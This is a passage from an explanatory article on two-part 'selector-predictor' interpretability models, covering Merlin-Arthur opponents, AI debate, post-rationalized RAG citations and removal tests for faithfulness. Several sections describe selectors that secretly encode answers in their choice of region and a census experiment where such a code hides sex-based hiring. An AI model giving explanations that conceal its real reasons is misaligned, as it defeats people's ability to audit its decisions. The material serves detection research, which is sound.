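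Jacovi and Goldberg say that a reader might understand a highlight either as a summary of what matters, made before an answer is chosen, or as evidence for an answer already reached. A two-part model presents its region as a summary, but nothing in its training ensures that the region is one.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose openly treating the highlight as evidence. The predictor first answers from the whole input. The selector then looks for a part of the input that leads the same predictor to the same answer. The user learns that this part is enough for the model to reach its answer, with no claim that the model used nothing else. This doesn't reduce accuracy, because the answer comes from the whole input. In the results that Jacovi and Goldberg collected, models that answered from a highlight usually made more errors than models with the full text, in one case about three times as many.

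For images, this would give up the exclusion guarantee, since the water could affect the answer directly. Zheng and colleagues prefer selection to come first. They also warn that a predictor may behave arbitrarily when words are missing from the text it receives. Jacovi and Goldberg try to prevent this by also training the predictor on randomly highlighted texts.

### Checking a region like a quotation

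A defender of two-part models can reply that how the model chose the region doesn't matter as long as the region supports the answer. If a lawyer quotes a clause from a contract, we can check whether it supports her claim without knowing whether she read the whole contract first or made the claim and then looked for support.

Fok and Weld (2023) make a general case for this view in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an explanation of a single decision helps people mainly by letting them verify the answer, and that its faithfulness matters less. If a program draws a path out of a maze, anyone can follow it to confirm that the maze has a way out, however the program found the path.

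Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed such a check. In all five cases where it did, people working with an AI system did better than either people or the system alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the system's answer and its confidence. Fok and Weld judged for themselves which explanations allowed a check, so the pattern is suggestive but not conclusive.

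The reply works well for reading text on a page. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (Indrehus, Duric and colleagues, 2026) describes CoExVQA, a model that draws a box on a document and then reads the answer from the box alone. In a study, 17 people reliably told its right answers from its wrong ones, and could work out correct answers from the explanations alone. When the model was right, its boxes covered on average 70% of the area containing the true answer, compared with 13% when it was wrong, so many of its errors should be easy to spot.

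People also seem willing to check the evidence behind a model's answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a fact-checking study in which participants could open two passages of evidence before accepting or declining a model's verdict. Sixty-four percent opened both passages for every claim, and they often used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations.

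Other models can do some of the checking. To build a set of difficult questions, *ZoomGain* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2026) had several vision-language models answer each question ten times from a crop alone, and kept the question only if every model gave the expected answer often enough. A similar test could screen a two-part model's regions before anyone sees them.

#### When the region lacks context

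For questions about relative position, such as the one about the telephone and the hand lamp, widening the region to include both objects can be enough to answer them. In one comparison in *SEER* (2026), a model judged spatial relations about as accurately from a crop around both objects (75.9%) as from the whole image (75.3%).

Even when a person can verify an answer from a region, the model may not have been able to use the region in the same way. In *Composition, Not Conversation*, Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) separated 93 scenes into a background layer and layers for individual objects. For each question, people marked the smallest set of layers from which a person could still answer it. Vision-language models could do worse with only these layers than with the complete scene. So when a reader confirms that a region supports an answer, we learn something about the region but little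 about how the predictor used it.

#### When the region misleads by omission

An accurate quotation can still mislead. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) gives the example of a German newspaper's report on a poll about the public broadcaster ARD. The newspaper wrote that only half of respondents considered ARD's political orientation balanced, while 22% thought it leaned left. The sentence suggests that the public sees ARD as left-wing, but it leaves out what the remaining respondents thought. A reader who sees only that sentence may not notice the omission.

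Cropped photographs can mislead in the same way, and *Dissecting Image Crops* (2020) describes them as central to recent media disinformation. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) examined news previews made of a headline and an image, and found that adding the missing background was often enough to correct a misleading one.

The belly patches in our example mislead because they leave out the bird's bill, which would have shown the mistake. The patches support "waterbird", and a user who checks them will find nothing wrong. The user can find the bill in the full photograph, but then they are identifying the bird themselves, and the region has saved them no work. Fok and Weld make a similar point about highlighted text. The highlights in a film review can all be positive even when the reviewer concludes that the film is terrible.

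#### When the support comes after the answer

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) gives some idea of how often this happens in language models that cite sources. Khan and Bhuyan had a model answer questions from five passages and cite one for each sentence. They then copied four words from an answer into a passage the model had not cited, and ran the model again. On two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citation moved to the altered passage about one time in seven, and on a third set about one time in eleven. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited the summary of a Batman cartoon, although an article about Ledger was still available.

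*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls this post-rationalization: the model produces an answer first, then looks for something to support it. A reader can still check a single answer by opening the cartoon summary and seeing that it is a poor source. But the citation doesn't show why the model chose that answer or whether the model's next answer will be right.

Fok and Weld limit their argument to single decisions for this reason. A developer who wants to know whether a bird classifier will work in a new forest needs to understand how the selector behaves in general. So does an auditor who can inspect only a few of the classifier's thousand answers.

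### Making the choice itself open to inspection

*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) proposes a standard that can apply to one part of a model. The part is explainable if someone can state a verifiable hypothesis about its behaviour. For a selector, the hypothesis might be "it passes on every patch that shows the bird". We could test this by comparing masks with outlines of birds, and by changing the background to see whether the mask stays the same. Several designs make such a hypothesis easier to state.

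#### Parts that people can name

iFAM's selector assigns patches to a fixed set of parts, which are the same for every image and every class. The parts have no names at first, but a person who looks at a few images with the parts in different colours can often tell what each one covers. If a part covers something irrelevant, the user can leave it out of the mask for all images, without retraining the model.

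In the eight-part version for MetaShift, removing the part that covered indoor furnishings raised worst-group accuracy from 78.8% to 81.7%, while removing any other part lowered accuracy or had no effect. A program can also find such a part by removing each one in turn and measuring accuracy on labelled images. This works only if those images include cases where the misleading part causes wrong answers.

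Aniraj and colleagues also tried removing individual patches that fit their part poorly. The program drops any patch whose vector is farther from its part's prototype than those of 99% of the training patches assigned to that part. The table gives results for both interventions with eight parts. The MetaShift figures are accuracy in per cent, and the X-ray figures are AUC, for which guessing gives 50. The worst X-ray group is scans without a chest tube.

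| | MetaShift, worst group | MetaShift, all | X-rays, worst group | X-rays, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 78.8 | 84.5 | 65.9 | 92.1 |
| One part removed | 81.7 | 84.7 | 67.3 | 90.6 |
| One part and poorly fitting patches removed | 83.0 | 84.8 | 69.0 | 91.1 |

On the X-rays, the removed part covers the centre of the chest, where collapsed lungs seldom appear but drainage tubes often do. The overall score fell by a point, perhaps because the tubes had helped the model on other scans. On MetaShift, the four-part version scores 88.6% without intervention, so removing the furnishings only partly fixes a problem caused by using too many parts.

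The same interventions raised PDiscoFormer's worst-group scores by only about one point on MetaShift and 0.1 points on the X-rays. PDiscoFormer masks late, so information about a sofa can remain in the cat's patches after the part covering the sofa is removed. Inspecting the parts is therefore much more useful when removing a part also removes its information.

Even with named parts, we don't know exactly why the selector put a given patch in the mask. It assigns patches by comparing deep vectors, which can contain information from the whole image. But iFAM passes along every part of the object it finds, so it has less freedom to include the belly and leave out the head.

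#### A query that people can read

If the selector is a detector with the fixed query "bird", we can hypothesise that it returns a box around the bird. The detector is still an opaque network, but a user can see whether the box surrounds the bird. A box around the whole bird would include both the belly and the bill.

*Revealing Epistemic Uncertainty in MLLMs via Causal-Invariant Masking* (2026) uses such a detector in a method for estimating when a vision-language model's answers are wrong. It draws one box around all the objects relevant to the question. In one test, replacing the detector with another changed the method's score from 76.8 to 77.7, so the choice of detector mattered little. Shen and colleagues make a stricter comparison by asking three models to locate what the same description refers to. They keep the description only if each model returns exactly one box and the boxes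 overlap substantially. If independent models agree on the box, the query is a good explanation of why the selector chose it.

A readable rule for choosing a region is not enough to explain the answer if the rule itself depends on the answer. In *Look Where It Counts*, Tiwari, Naik and colleagues (2026) give a vision-language model the full image with each of 16 crops in turn, and choose the crop that makes the model most certain of an answer. On V* questions about the attributes of objects, this raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 70.4% to 85.2%, while a random crop raised it only to 71.4%. But suppose the question is what a glove is made of, and the model gives leather a 90% probability with one crop and rubber an 80% probability with another. The rule chooses the first crop even if the glove is rubber, so the user sees the region that best supports the wrong answer.

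#### A selector with less capacity

A small selector might be less able to reach a conclusion of its own. Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, compared small and large networks in the same two-part design, using beer reviews. They scored how closely the selected words matched the words people had marked, with 100 as a perfect match. A small recurrent network scored 41.8, and BERT, a much larger language model, scored 32.0. BERT also reached the right answer from mostly meaningless words more often than the small network did.

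The comparison changed both parts of the model, so it doesn't isolate the selector's effect. Yuan and colleagues' proposed design also uses a large model and scored higher than the small networks, so size alone isn't the problem. Even a small recurrent network has far too many weights for a person to read.

Giving the selector a low-resolution copy of the photograph would hide fine details, such as the shape of the bill, which is the evidence it should use in our example. The selector could still easily recognize a large area of water, which is the background that misleads it.

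#### A region that the user chooses

The user can also choose the region instead of the selector. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a procedure for someone who disagrees with a model's answer. The model first answers from the whole input. The user then names a different answer and marks the part of the input that they think supports it, and the predictor runs on that part alone. If it doesn't give the user's answer, the user knows that this evidence leads the model to a different answer. If it does, a program searches for the smallest addition to that part that restores the model's original answer.

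In an automated version of the procedure, a model classified a business story about a fault in Siemens phones as science and technology. Without the headline, it gave the correct answer. Adding back any one of three headline words, including "Siemens", restored the mistake.

With our bird, the user could mark ten patches of the head and find that the predictor answers "land bird". If adding one patch of water then changes the answer to "waterbird", the user has found the cause of the error. The predictor must be able to answer from any region the user might mark, and the search can be slow. Testing each of the remaining 186 patches takes 186 runs, and testing every pair takes 17,205.

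## Can an opposing selector expose a misleading choice?

A user can challenge only one answer at a time by marking another region and rerunning the predictor. A second selector can automate similar challenges throughout training if it is rewarded for finding patches in the same photograph that lead the predictor to a wrong answer. If the predictor has learned that a top-left patch means "land bird", the second selector can exploit that code as easily as the first selector can.

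### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) built a classifier on this idea in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*. The names Merlin and Arthur come from theoretical computer science, where Merlin is an untrusted prover and Arthur checks his proofs. Here Merlin is the selector, Arthur is the predictor, and Morgana is the opposing selector. The predictor receives one region at a time, with no record of which selector chose it, and can answer "don't know".

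Its loss combines the two cases:

loss = (1 − γ) · (loss on the selector's region) + γ · (loss on the opponent's region)

Only the correct label counts as a good answer when the model sees the selector's region, but "don't know" also counts when it sees the opponent's region. Training adjusts the selector to lower the loss on its own region and the opponent to raise the loss on the region it picks. The weight γ sets how strongly training favors resisting the opponent.

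Suppose the selector and predictor have settled on the position code from our toy case:

1. The selector passes on the top-left patch for every land bird and the bottom-right patch for every waterbird. The predictor is always right.
2. Given a waterbird, the opponent passes on the top-left patch, and the predictor answers "land bird". The opponent does the reverse for land birds, so it succeeds every time.
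3. The same patch of sky could now come from either selector. The predictor's best response is "don't know".
4. The code no longer produces right answers. The selector does better with patches that the opponent can't find in photographs of the other kind of bird, such as a webbed foot.

The opponent also discourages some one-sided evidence. In the previous section, a pale belly became a reliable sign of a waterbird because the selector passed it on only when the background was water. The opponent can pass on a land bird's pale belly whatever the background, so the predictor learns that a pale belly can belong to either kind of bird.

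### How informative the region must be

Two error rates describe how well the trained model works, and anyone can measure them on test images:

- *Completeness* is how often the predictor is right from the selector's region. Its error rate, ε_c, is the share of failures in the class where the model does worse.
- *Soundness* is how often the predictor avoids a wrong answer on the opponent's region. Its error rate, ε_s, is the opponent's success rate in the class where it does better.

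What we want to know is the region's precision. Take a selected region and find every image that contains the same pixels in the same place. Precision is the share of those images with the same label, averaged over the selector's choices. For the patch of sky it is 0.5. We can't measure precision directly on photographs, because a region large enough to identify a bird almost never recurs. But Wäldchen and colleagues prove a lower limit:

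precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − k·ε_s / (1 − ε_c + k·ε_s/B), where k = κ/α

B is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller one, and κ and α describe the data and the opponent. The table uses invented error rates and two equally common classes. Its last column converts precision into bits of information about the label, where 1 bit is enough to identify the label with certainty.

| Case | ε_c | ε_s | k | Precision at least | Information at least |
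|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low error rates | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.53 bits |
| Same error rates, larger k | 0.05 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.61 | 0.03 bits |
| Position code | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 bits |

The guarantee almost disappears when k is 10, so a great deal depends on these assumptions:

- There are two classes, and every image clearly belongs to one of them.
- The opponent is nearly as good as the selector at finding the selector's kind of evidence. The ratio of their success rates, on images that contain such evidence, is α.
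- The two classes don't spread the same evidence too unevenly, which κ measures.
- The test images represent the images on which people will use the model.

An example with fish and fruit shows the effect of a large κ. One class has six images with a different single fish in each, and one image with six pieces of fruit. The other class has six images with one piece of fruit each, and one image with all six fish. The selector shows a fish for the first class and a piece of fruit for the second. Each fish appears once in each class, so it gives no information about the label. Yet the selector's choice signals the correct class for 12 of the 14 images, and the opponent can exploit only the two images with six objects. Both error rates are 1/7. Here κ is 6, which correctly lowers the guaranteed precision to 0.36.

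Nobody can yet confirm that κ is small for a real dataset. It can't exceed the number of regions a selector could choose in one image, but there are about 18 quadrillion ways to choose ten patches out of 196. Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that a selector would struggle to find and exploit the uneven patterns that make κ large.

Even a valid guarantee concerns only the data. In the Waterbirds training set, about 95% of the birds appear over the expected background. A selector could show water for waterbirds and land for land birds, and the opponent could exploit this in only about 5% of images. Both error rates would be about 0.05, as in the first row of the table, and the guaranteed precision would be about 0.90, which is fair because water does predict "waterbird" in these images. A person who sees the water can recognize the bias, but the opponent does little to stop the selector from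 relying on the background.

### Tests on digits and census records

Handwritten digits are simple enough to measure precision on. In one example, Wäldchen and colleagues found that 13 images shared the pixels selected from a 4, and all 13 were 4s. The theoretical lower bound, assuming κ and α do not weaken it, was always below the measured precision. It was close to the measured value for larger masks but far below it for very small ones.

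A model trained on five digits without an opponent made few errors even when the selected pixels alone gave little information about the digit. Adding an opponent removed this hidden communication, and errors on small masks rose, as they should when a few pixels don't contain enough evidence.

A test on census records simulated a company that wants to hire only men and hide the reason. The selector could show the predictor one entry per record, and training penalized the selector for showing the person's sex. Without an opponent, the selector showed "education" for men and "working hours" for women, and the predictor used the choice of entry as a code for sex. With an opponent and the same penalty, the selector went back to showing the person's sex. A heavier penalty made it hide the person's sex again, but accuracy then fell to 45%.

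When the researchers restored the entries for marital status and relationship, the selector could hide sex and still reach 71%, mostly by showing "relationship". That entry counts as informative because it is closely linked to sex. People have to decide whether a company may use it.

In these experiments, both selectors received the correct label as well as the input. The results therefore show whether convincing evidence exists, but not whether a selector could find it in an unlabelled photograph.

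### False correlations from clean data

Liu and colleagues, who reported the case of a full stop chosen as the rationale for a positive beer review, argue that selection itself can create such codes. As with the position code, a chance imbalance is enough to start one. Even if full stops are equally common in positive and negative reviews, the selector may happen to pass on more of them from positive reviews. The predictor trains only on what it receives, so it can learn to associate full stops with positive reviews.

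One experiment tested this by no longer rewarding the selector for right answers, so that it passed on an arbitrary 10% of each review. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews scored only about 58% on the same fragments, so the fragments contained little real evidence. However, the first predictor did poorly on new reviews, so some of its 95% may come from ordinary memorization of the fragments rather than from a code.

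Their attack is better evidence. The attacker learned to select words from each review that make the predictor give the opposite label, such as a full stop from a negative review. It succeeded very often against an ordinary two-part model. Training the predictor to give both labels equal probability on the attacker's selections reduced the attack's success rate to about 50%, the rate expected from random answers.

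The attacker can also select genuine evidence, such as the one complaint in a positive review. The predictor has to learn that the complaint means "negative" when the selector chooses it and nothing when the attacker does. Liu and colleagues show that the predictor should still give "negative" a probability of at least 0.75, provided such complaints are at least as common in negative reviews as in positive ones. The method makes the predictor less certain about genuine evidence but doesn't reverse its answer.

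In nine tests on beer reviews, the extra training raised plausibility, measured as the match with human highlights, by 0.9 to 9.0 points on a 100-point scale. The method was tested on text and on graphs, which are networks of linked points, but not on images.

### Looking for evidence in the leftovers

The opponent in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* predicts the label from the words that the selector leaves out. The selector pays a penalty if the opponent does too well:

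penalty = max(L_p − L_c + h, 0)

L_p is the predictor's loss, L_c is the opponent's loss, and h is the required gap between them. Suppose h is 0.5 and the selector uses the position code. The predictor's loss is 0, but the opponent's loss is only 0.03 because it receives the other 195 patches, which show the whole bird. The penalty is 0.47. If the selector instead passes the whole bird to the predictor and the background is uninformative, the predictor's loss might be 0.03 and the opponent's 0.69, so there would be no penalty.

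This also discourages the selector from selecting the belly and leaving out the head, since the opponent can use the head. The table shows the method's accuracy, in per cent, on short beer reviews, with about eight words selected per review. A model given the full text scored 87.1%.

| Model | From the selected words | From the leftovers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary selector | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| Ordinary selector with opponent | 82.9 | 73.2 |
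| Selector that predicts the label first | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| Same selector with opponent | 85.3 | 73.6 |

A selector that explicitly predicts the label before choosing words gave the best accuracy, but it left nearly all the evidence outside its selection. The opponent largely corrected this, though a good deal of evidence still remained in the unselected words, which predicted the label with 73.6% accuracy, well above the 50% expected from guessing.

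Wäldchen and colleagues point out a code that this opponent can't detect. A simplified version uses four reviews: "The film was good", "The film was bad", "The film was not good" and "The film was not bad". The selector always sends the predictor "good" or "bad", and adds "The" if the review contains "not". The predictor can learn that "The" reverses the meaning, so it is always right. The words left for the opponent are either "The film was" or "film was not", and each occurs once with a positive review and once with a negative one. The opponent can only guess, even though the explanation leaves out "not".

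For photographs, the method also favours large regions. To leave no evidence outside the region, the selector may have to include the entire bird and, if the background predicts the label, much of the water.

### Debating over pixels

Irving, Christiano and Amodei had already tested opposing selectors in *AI safety via debate* (2018), which proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more knowledgeable than themselves. In a small experiment, two debaters saw a handwritten digit that was hidden from a judge. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing pixels, and the judge chose an answer from those pixels.

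The judge was a network trained to recognize digits from randomly chosen pixels. The debaters were search programs that tried thousands of possible continuations before each move. The table shows the percentage of debates that the correct digit won.

| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debaters | Debate, false digit can change | Debate, false digit fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2 | 59.7 | 85.2 |
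| 6 | 59.4 | 74.4 | 88.9 |

The often-quoted rise in the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% overstates the effect of choosing the pixels. With random pixels, the judge chose among ten digits, but with the false digit fixed in advance, it chose between only two. The liar could, however, try all nine false digits and won if any of them worked. When the false digit could change, the judge chose among all ten, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 74.4%.

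The experiment also didn't include an honest debater working alone. With perfect play, such a debater would do at least as well as in a debate, because it could choose all six pixels. But a lone liar could also choose all six, and the judge couldn't tell whether the pixels came from the honest debater or the liar.

A debate judge sees both sides' evidence together, which allows another code. Wäldchen and colleagues give an example with pairs of neighbouring numbers, such as (3, 4) in one class and (3, 2) in the other. The honest side always reveals the smaller number, and the judge assumes that the hidden one is larger. For (3, 4), the judge sees 3 and infers 4. The liar can only repeat 3 or reveal 4, which completes the pair. The judge is always right, although each number on its own is equally common in both classes. A Merlin-Arthur opponent would break this code by sending 4 alone, which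 the predictor would mistake for part of (5, 4), a pair from the other class. The judge in the digit experiment could not have learned such a code, because it trained on random pixels and then stayed fixed.

#### Later debates about images

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) mentions a follow-up that used debate to train an image classifier. More recent work mostly uses arguments in words. In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) had two vision-language models argue whenever they disagreed about an image. A language model that couldn't see the image judged from their descriptions and arguments. When Molmo-O, one of the weaker models, disagreed with another model, it was right 30.7% of the time. On the same questions, the judge was right 46.5% of the time after questioning Molmo-O alone and 59.3% after a debate. For Qwen2.5-VL, the strongest model,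 the figures were 55.0%, 59.9% and 60.5%, so adding an opponent improved the judge's accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points.

Unlike a revealed pixel, a description of the image can be false. A judge that also sees the image can check the description against it, as *Seeing Before Agreeing* (2026) instructs its debate judge to do. But the answer can then depend on any part of the image, and the judge may still rely on the words. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that access to the image improved judges' accuracy by less than 5%. The judges tended to prefer whichever answer sounded more informative, even when it contradicted the image. When the more informative-sounding answer was wrong in half of the cases, they were right only about 55% of the time.

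### Stronger opponents and larger images

An opponent's low success rate may mean that the predictor is hard to mislead, or only that the opponent is weak. In the digit experiments by Wäldchen and colleagues, a neural-network opponent became unstable once the predictor became hard to mislead, and was slow to recover when a new weakness appeared. They replaced the network with an optimization program that searches each image afresh. It finds weaknesses at once but takes up to 200 steps per image. Training doesn't have to fully converge, because developers can save the model at a good point and measure its error rates then. An auditor could also test the saved model with a stronger opponent.

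Training on larger images has been much harder. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025) compares the original method, which selects pixels, with its own version, which selects concepts. For photographs, CLIP scores how well the whole image matches each phrase in a fixed vocabulary. The selector passes 32 of these scores to the predictor, and an opposing selector chooses 32 others to mislead the predictor. For CLEVR-Hans3, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, another program supplies the concepts. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

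| Images | Ordinary network | Selected pixels | Selected concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 97.9 | 96.6 | 98.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5 | 15.3 | 83.3 |
| ImageNet | 76.0 | 35.1 | 67.0 |

The pixel version works on simple shapes but fails on photographs. In every case, it still avoided wrong answers on the opponent's regions more than 96% of the time. This score is limited evidence of success, because a predictor that always answered "don't know" would score 100%.

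The concept version recovers most of the accuracy, but Turan and colleagues report that training with an opponent remains less stable than training a simple classifier on the concepts. They also don't calculate the guaranteed precision, because there is generally no way to estimate κ and α from data. Their test of misleading correlations agrees with the Waterbirds calculation above. On a seven-class version of the shapes, the model's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 92.2% when a misleading link between shapes and labels disappeared. When 20% of the training images lacked the link, the fall was about one point.

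Selecting concepts also removes the guarantee that excluded pixels cannot affect the answer. As in late masking, CLIP processes the whole photograph before the selector removes anything. In our example of a land bird over water, the water could raise the score for "seagull", and a user who found "seagull" among the 32 concepts would have no region to check.

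## Which tests show that the region explains the answer?

Training with an opponent can make misleading regions rarer, but developers still have to test the finished model. The two usual tests keep only the region or remove it. A two-part model automatically passes the first test and can pass the second by encoding the answer in its choice of region. It therefore needs another test, in which developers edit the background and let the selector choose again.

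### Keeping the region and removing it

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for text models, gave formulas for both tests:

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

Here x is the whole input, r is the region, and m is the probability that the model assigns to its original answer. A sufficient region has a sufficiency score near 0, because this probability drops little when the model receives only the region. A necessary region has a high comprehensiveness score.

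The table applies the formulas to invented probabilities for three models that classify the land bird over water. For the two-part models, "region only" and "rest only" mean that the predictor receives those patches directly.

| Model and region | Usual answer | Region only | Rest only | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, head | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
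| Two-part model, head | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Two-part model, position code | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

A two-part model always has a sufficiency score of 0, even if the region shows only sky, because m(x) and m(r) are the same calculation. This score confirms that the predictor used only the region, but it is no evidence that the region contained the information needed to answer or that the selector had an acceptable reason for choosing it. DeYoung and colleagues call such models "inherently faithful" and score their selections only for agreement with human highlights, which tests neither claim.

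The position code also gets the best comprehensiveness score. Its predictor never learned to use the pixels, so it can only guess when it receives the other patches. But comprehensiveness falls from 0.50 to 0 if we black out the top-left patch in the photograph and run the whole model again. The selector still recognizes the bird and chooses the top-left position, and the predictor still predicts "land bird" with a probability of 1.00. A large gap between the two versions of the removal test is therefore a warning sign. A subtler code could avoid this gap, and scores such as EVAL-X are better suited to finding such codes.

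Average scores can also mislead. A model that ignores the image and answers from the question alone has perfect sufficiency, since it gives the same answer from any region. Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, found many questions on which a model lost less than one percentage point when given only the relevant objects, but also lost less than 20 points when given only the irrelevant ones. They propose counting an answer as grounded only if it stays the same with the relevant objects alone and changes with the irrelevant objects alone. People annotate which objects are relevant, so the measure tests plausibility and faithfulness together.

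### Two identical road signs

A region can fail the removal test even when the predictor used it and it was enough to give the answer. Suppose a photograph shows two identical stop signs and the question is whether there is a stop sign. The selector passes the left one to the predictor, which answers "yes" with a probability of 0.98. If we remove the left sign, the predictor gives the same answer with the same probability from the right one, so comprehensiveness is 0.

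Photographs contain a lot of this redundancy. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every ImageNet picture with a constant colour and trained a new network on the result. The network was right 63.53% of the time, compared with 76.68% for one trained on intact pictures.

Hooker and colleagues handle redundancy by removing more and more of the image, since accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy of the evidence is gone. For a two-part model, we can remove the selected region, run the selector again, remove its new choice, and repeat until the answer changes. This takes two rounds with the road signs and shows that either sign was enough. The same test might show that the bird's head, wing and feet each lead to "land bird".

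### Pictures with holes in them

A removal test also changes the picture in a way that may not have appeared in the network's training data. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) tested a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, on ImageNet photographs with square patches blacked out. When half of each picture was gone, the network labelled far too many of them "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton" because it was responding to the pattern of black squares.

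A removal test can fail to distinguish a network's own explanation from a random one. Jain and colleagues compared four explanations of a ResNet's answers by blacking out the patches ranked highest in each. One explanation was the ResNet's own, one was random, and two came from other networks. Blacking out the patches changed the answers about equally often for all four.

A vision transformer can drop patches instead of painting over them. When Jain and colleagues dropped patches, the transformer usually kept its answer or gave a related one, and its own explanation did best in the same comparison. Two-part models like iFAM already drop patches before the predictor, which avoids the black squares. But a predictor that has only received small regions may still respond strangely to the 186 leftover patches.

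#### Retraining

Training a network on pictures with missing patches makes such pictures familiar to it. When Jain and colleagues trained the ResNet with half of the patches removed at random, it changed its answers much less often in the removal test. Hooker and colleagues' ROAR test trains a new network for each amount of removal. Without retraining, the network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5% when 90% of the pixels were removed at random. With retraining, accuracy was 63.53%, so most of the drop came from the unfamiliarity of the pictures rather than lost information.

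But the retrained network is a different model, and it may learn to use evidence that the original did not use, such as the feet of a bird that the original recognized by its bill. The test then measures how much information is left in the pictures, which is only indirect evidence about the model that gave the answer.

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the shape of the hole. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the masks from several heatmap methods, without the image pixels. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full pictures. An explanation that selects exactly the right pixels can therefore score badly, since removing them leaves the outline of the object for the retrained network to use.

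#### Filling in

Rong and colleagues make removed pixels harder to detect by replacing each one with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. They ranked eight heatmap methods by removing the most important pixels first, and again by removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 when they filled the removed pixels with a constant colour and 0.61 when they used the averaged filling. Retraining then made little difference to the rankings, so they recommend skipping it, which cuts computing time by about 99%.

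A heatmap can still score well for reasons unrelated to how well it explains the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred heatmaps before using them to choose which pixels to remove. Blurring can't add information about the model, yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and in 78 of 81 under the method of Rong and colleagues. This seems to be because blurred maps select solid blocks of pixels, whose removal lowers accuracy more. On bird photographs, a retrained network's accuracy was 28.15% when a random rectangle covering half of the picture was removed, and 70.99% when the same number of scattered pixels was removed.

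The random region used for comparison should have the same size and shape as the selected one. Two-part models often select compact regions, and if we compare these with random patches scattered over the photograph, the selected region may look important merely because it is in one piece.

### Letting the selector choose again

Neither removal nor retraining tests whether the background influenced the choice of region. The fixed-mask check can't do so either, because it holds that choice constant. To find out, we can run the two-part model on pairs of photographs:

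1. Run the whole model on a photograph x and save its mask S and its answer.
2. Make a copy x′ with a different background, leaving every pixel of the selected region unchanged.
3. Run the predictor on x′ with the saved mask.
4. Run the whole model on x′, with the selector free to choose a new mask S′.
5. Compare the answers and the masks.

Step 3 keeps the original region S and computes g(x′_S, S). Step 4 runs the selector on x′ to get S′ = s(x′), then computes g(x′_S′, S′). If the exclusion guarantee holds, step 3 gives the original answer, so any change in the answer at step 4 must come from the selector choosing a different region.

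In the earlier example, the selector chose the pale belly when the background was water and the head when it was forest. Suppose the model gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.92 with the water background. If we change the background to forest but keep the saved mask, the probability stays at 0.92. If the selector can choose again, the probability falls to 0.15. The difference of 0.77 is the effect of the background on the answer.

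| Saved mask: answer | Free selector: region | Free selector: answer | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Same | This edit had no effect |
| Same | Different | Same | The background affected the region but not the answer |
| Same | Different | Different | The background changed the answer through the selector |
| Different | Any | Any | Information is leaking past the mask |

Over many photographs, the share in the third row estimates how often the shown region leaves out something that decided the answer.

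A selector may also be unstable under trivial changes. In the film-review experiment by Zheng and colleagues, swapping in a single synonym sometimes changed the selected words. The test therefore needs a control, such as replacing the water with different water. If the answer changes 15% of the time when forest replaces the water and 14% when other water does, the selector is unstable, but there is little sign that it relies on water. If the figures are 15% and 1%, the selector probably relies on water.

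The edited photographs should look real, because the selector processes the whole picture and could respond to a crude edit as the ResNet did to black squares. Backgrounds from other photographs are a reasonable choice, as long as they don't contain another bird.

Editing only the background would miss some cases where the selector encodes the answer in its choice of patch. A selector that recognizes the land bird and passes on a patch of sky as a code will do the same when the background is forest. We can catch this by replacing the land bird with a waterbird and leaving the patch of sky unchanged. With the saved mask, the answer is still "land bird", but when the selector is free to choose again, it picks the bottom-right patch and the answer becomes "waterbird". The new answer is correct, but the test still shows that the patch of sky didn't explain the old one, because the same patch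 was available in both photographs and the answer changed when the bird did.

Even so, it may be correct for a selector to respond to parts of the image outside the region it selects. For example, adding a second, larger bird there should probably change the selection. We have to decide for each edit whether the answer should change, and a pass covers only the kinds of edit we tried.

The selector was free to choose its region in iFAM's swapped-background tests, but the results are accuracies over whole sets of images. They don't compare each bird's mask and answer before and after the swap, so they can't show how often a new region caused an error.

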